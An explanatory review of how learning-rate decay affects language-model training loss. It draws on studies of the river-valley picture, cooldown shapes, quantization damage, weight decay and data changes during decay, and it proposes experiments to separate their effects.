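The usual explanation for the late drop in loss is that decay mostly reveals progress already made. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with steep walls and a river that runs gently downhill along the floor. Lasting progress means moving down the river. At a high learning rate, the weights move along it quickly, but gradient noise also makes them bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss high. Decay stops the bouncing, and the loss drops to the level of the floor.

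The simplest loss of this kind has two weights, $x$ across the valley and $y$ along it:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2 - y$$

Each update at rate $\eta$ moves $y$ forward by $\eta$, which lowers the loss by the same amount. If the gradient for $x$ has random errors of variance $\sigma^2$, then $x$ settles into fluctuations that add about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the average loss. The progress per update and the loss added by the fluctuations are therefore both proportional to the learning rate. The table shows two runs that start on the valley floor, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 800$.

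| Approximate change in loss after 100 updates | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| From progress along the floor | −10 | −2 |
| From bouncing | +20 | +4 |
| Total | +10 | +2 |
| Total once the bouncing stops | −10 | −2 |

Before decay, the run with the higher rate looks worse, although it has made five times as much progress.

Wen and colleagues proved a more general version, in which progress along the river depends on the accumulated learning rate and the loss from bouncing depends on the current rate. With gradient noise, their proof covers only a straight river. Progress continues during decay, so some of the gain is acquired then. But a linear decay to zero over the last tenth of a run contributes only about 5 percent of the run's accumulated learning rate. If a circuit forms when the accumulated learning rate reaches a fixed value, it is unlikely to form in that stretch.

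To look for the valley in a real network, Wen and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then blended its weights from 20 and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions. The blends had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as if the two sat on opposite walls of the valley. They also trained a second copy from the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a decaying learning rate. Between its first and last checkpoints, the loss fell smoothly, as expected on a path down to the valley floor.

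Another of their experiments shows that two models with similar losses can have made different amounts of progress. They trained models with 600 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, using either a cosine schedule or one that stayed at its peak until a short decay, and both ended with similar losses. They then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens under each schedule. The models that had spent the first half mostly at the peak rate finished with lower losses whichever schedule came next. Ignoring warmup, those models had about 1.7 times the accumulated learning rate of the cosine models at the halfway point, which fits the valley picture well.

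### Which predictions decay improves

Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep walls come from predictions with several plausible answers. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model learns to predict a name from a city. At the minimum of the loss, the total curvature for city $i$ is

$$U_i = 1 - \sum_j P_{ij}^2$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of its residents with name $j$. If 99 percent of residents have one name and the rest share another, $U_i$ is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9, or 45 times as high. The model can keep learning the nearly certain name at a high rate, but it needs small updates to get ten probabilities right.

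They tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on sentences about such cities, once at a constant rate and once with decay. Decay lowered the loss more for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.39. For the most predictable cities, the constant rate did slightly better.

If this holds for ordinary text, decay should mainly improve the model's probabilities where several words could come next, and help less with tasks such as copying a repeated string, where the answer is nearly certain. High learning rates don't always favour predictable answers, though. In the data of Li, Wei and Ma, the model learned the low-noise pattern only after the decay, because that pattern was hard to fit.

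### What happens during the cooldown

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied the final decay, or cooldown, on its own in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 updates, or 2.7 billion tokens, then trained many copies of it for another 6,600 updates while lowering the learning rate to zero in different ways.

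The validation loss closely followed the shape of the learning rate curve, as expected if bouncing accounts for most of the drop. Comparing two cooldown shapes also supports this explanation. If $x$ runs from 0 to 1 over the cooldown, the "sqrt" shape sets the rate to $1-\sqrt{x}$ of its starting value, and the "square" shape sets it to $1-x^2$. The sqrt shape falls quickly at first and adds the equivalent of only 2,200 updates at the full rate, while the square shape adds 4,400. If the drop came mainly from further progress, the square shape should have done better, but it ended with the higher loss.

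A cooldown can also lower the learning rate too quickly. For each shape, Dremov and colleagues trained nine copies on the same text in different orders, and compared their average loss with the loss of a model made by averaging their weights. The gap between the two measures how much loss comes from scatter among the copies. Shapes that kept the rate high for longer produced more scatter but a better averaged model, and the best shapes balanced these two effects. The sqrt shape did about as well as one that drops immediately to 70 percent of the rate and then falls in a straight line, which adds the equivalent of 2,310 updates. The cooldown therefore seems to involve some useful movement, which a model misses if it stops moving too early.

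Dremov and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the probe test. Every 1,000 updates during the cooldown, they trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the next token. The probes improved at every layer, and most in the last layers, so the gain isn't confined to the readout. It could still be a revealed gain, because jitter in the weights also makes hidden states noisier. Improvement in a general next-token probe also can't show whether any particular feature is new. The researchers say that these experiments led to no useful conclusions and that it remains unclear what mechanistic changes occur in the model during cooldown.

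### Averaging, quantization and curvature

The averaging test has been easier to run, and its most informative version comes from work on quantization. Quantization stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which changes every weight slightly and usually raises the loss. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured this damage throughout the training of several public models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage grew early in training, stayed fairly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then grew sharply when the rate began to fall.

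Earlier work attributed the damage from quantization to the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that the damage grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fitted a formula to Pythia checkpoints in which doubling the tokens raises the damage by about 45 percent. But Pythia's cosine schedule lowers the learning rate as the tokens accumulate. By update 98,000, the last checkpoint in that fit, the rate was down to 31 percent of its peak, so a fit to these checkpoints can't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a lower learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Precision* found the same trend with linear decay in a 30-million-parameter model, but that schedule also lowers the rate throughout the run.

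Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the effect of learning rate decay from that of the amount of training data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and started a decay at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens. The damage after decay was about the same each time. In a 70-million-parameter model, it still grew somewhat with the amount of data, so data may matter too, but the decay clearly matters more.

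Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suspect that the damage rises because the loss becomes more sharply curved, but they haven't shown that one causes the other. In the 160-million-parameter model, the curvature increased in many directions at once whenever the learning rate fell. Other work has found that sharpness also increases after a sudden drop in the rate. The network seems to move into a narrower part of the valley, where it couldn't have stayed at the higher rate. This doesn't fit the simplest valley picture, in which the walls keep the same steepness and a small random change to the weights would raise the loss by about the same amount before and after decay.

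Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged recent checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate. The averaged model had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints but a higher loss than models that had gone through decay. Some of the gain from decay was therefore already present in the weights. The rest wasn't necessarily learned during decay, because the average also includes older checkpoints that had made less progress. After quantization to 3 bits, the averaged models did as well as the decayed ones or better.

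The change in curvature also complicates the ablation test. If it makes a decayed network more sensitive to any disturbance, removing a circuit's heads may do more damage after decay even if the circuit hasn't changed. An experimenter should also remove some unrelated heads and check whether the damage from removing them grows as much.

### An advantage that a short decay hides

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the decay affects which gains become visible. Their explanation starts from a formula that splits the loss after $k$ updates into three parts:

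$$L_k = L_\infty + S(t_k) + \sum_{j \le k} K(t_k - t_j)\,\eta_j^2$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the effective learning rate at update $j$, and $t_k$ is the accumulated effective rate. $L_\infty$ is the loss that training cannot remove, and $S$ shrinks as training progresses. The sum is the noise left by past updates, and $K$ makes each contribution fade as $t$ grows.

Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high, so according to the formula, a run with it should make faster progress but also carry more noise. That noise can hide the progress until the rate falls, and then it needs time to fade. Fading depends on $t$, which hardly grows when the rate is near zero, so a short learning rate decay may end before the noise has faded.

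One experiment compared 135-million-parameter models trained with and without weight decay, using the same peak learning rate and total training length. When the learning rate fell over the last 10 percent of training, the run with weight decay finished with the higher loss. When it fell over the last 30 percent, the run with weight decay overtook the other during that period and finished with the lower loss. The longer learning rate decay leaves about three times as much accumulated learning rate for the noise to fade.

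Liu and colleagues describe the advantage as acquired early in training but not visible until later. The runs with a short learning rate decay support this reading. They spent longer at the peak rate, so weight decay had more time to build up an advantage, and it still didn't show. But the run with weight decay also had a higher effective learning rate during the learning rate decay, so it may have learned more in that phase. A stricter test would give the runs with and without weight decay the same effective rate from the start of the learning rate decay. If the advantage still appeared, it must have come from earlier training.

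A researcher who compares two runs at the end of a short decay could therefore conclude that a helpful setting is harmful. The same mistake could occur when comparing the models' abilities, although Liu and colleagues measured only the loss.

### Gains that show before the rate falls

A late gain can occur without a falling learning rate. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, applied weight decay to a model with 1.4 billion parameters for the first 44 percent of training and then switched it off. At that point, the model's loss was 0.26 nats higher than in a run without weight decay. The model caught up after 73 percent of training and finished with a loss 0.0275 nats lower. The scheduled learning rate was constant for the first 90 percent of the run, so the final learning rate decay can't have caused the crossover.

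The effect persisted because the weights stayed smaller than in the other run. They were 12 to 16 percent as large when the weight decay stopped and 60 to 66 percent as large at the end, so each later update changed them by a larger proportion.

To test whether the relative size of the updates explained the gain, Arefin and colleagues trained 162-million-parameter models with the size of the weights fixed. They set the relative size of each update to the values measured in earlier runs with and without temporary weight decay. Using the values from the run with temporary weight decay lowered the final loss by about 0.022 nats, slightly more than the 0.017 in the original runs. When they used those values only after the point where weight decay had stopped, the loss still fell by 0.018 nats. Using them only before that point, followed by ordinary training, lowered it by just 0.0003 nats.

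Most of this gain therefore came from training after the weight decay had ended, not from an improvement that was already complete but not yet visible. In that respect, the result differs from the account of Liu and colleagues.

The results conflict less than they seem to. In the larger model, the weights grew at least fourfold between the end of weight decay and the end of training. This greatly lowered the effective learning rate, probably mostly while the scheduled rate was still constant, and may have reduced the noise as a falling learning rate would. The experiment rules out the scheduled decay as the cause of the crossover, but not a fall in the effective rate.

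The finding doesn't hold for every training setup. Weight decay that began 60 percent of the way through training raised the final loss, and early weight decay did not help a 405-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, a common form of Adam. Most of the configurations used a single seed.

Which run looks better can also depend on when the runs are measured. In models with 405 million parameters, a run with weight decay at the very start had a lower loss than one with weight decay from the 20 percent mark when each was measured after the same amount of training since its weight decay stopped. At the end of training, the second run had the lower loss. Comparisons of when abilities appear in two such runs should therefore follow both to the end rather than rely on one checkpoint in the middle.

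### Better data arriving with the decay

Developers often switch to better training text during decay, and this switch can also lower the loss. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model for 13 European languages, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 10 percent of training. During that stretch, they raised the share of high-quality text, such as books, news and encyclopedias, to 30 percent. The loss dropped sharply, and they attribute the drop to the better text.

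Aksenova and colleagues tried several data mixtures for this phase. With the usual balance of languages, 10 percent high-quality text gave a test loss of 2.30 and 30 percent gave 2.16. When they repeated text in the less common languages, the losses were 2.28 and 2.17. Raising the share of high-quality text therefore lowered the loss by 0.11 to 0.14, while changing the balance of languages changed it by at most 0.02. But the learning rate fell in all four runs, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the decay. In other experiments the loss drops during decay without any change of data, so Aksenova and colleagues are probably wrong if they mean that the data explains the whole drop.

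A change of data can also lower the loss without any change in the model. If edited text is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, the training loss falls as soon as the data includes more of it, even though the network has learned nothing new and the decay has not revealed any earlier learning. To avoid mistaking this drop for a gain, researchers need to measure the loss on the same test text throughout training.

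The order of the new text matters too. Dremov and colleagues found that the last batches of a cooldown have almost no effect on the model, because the learning rate is close to zero by then. A mechanism that depends on the new text may therefore have to form early in the decay.

Training four branches from one checkpoint would separate the causes. Two would keep the old text and two would switch to the new, and in each pair one would hold the learning rate constant while the other lowered it. Researchers could then run the probe, ablation and averaging tests on each branch. If the decay takes up the last tenth of a run, the three extra branches add about 30 percent to the training compute, which is feasible for a small model.
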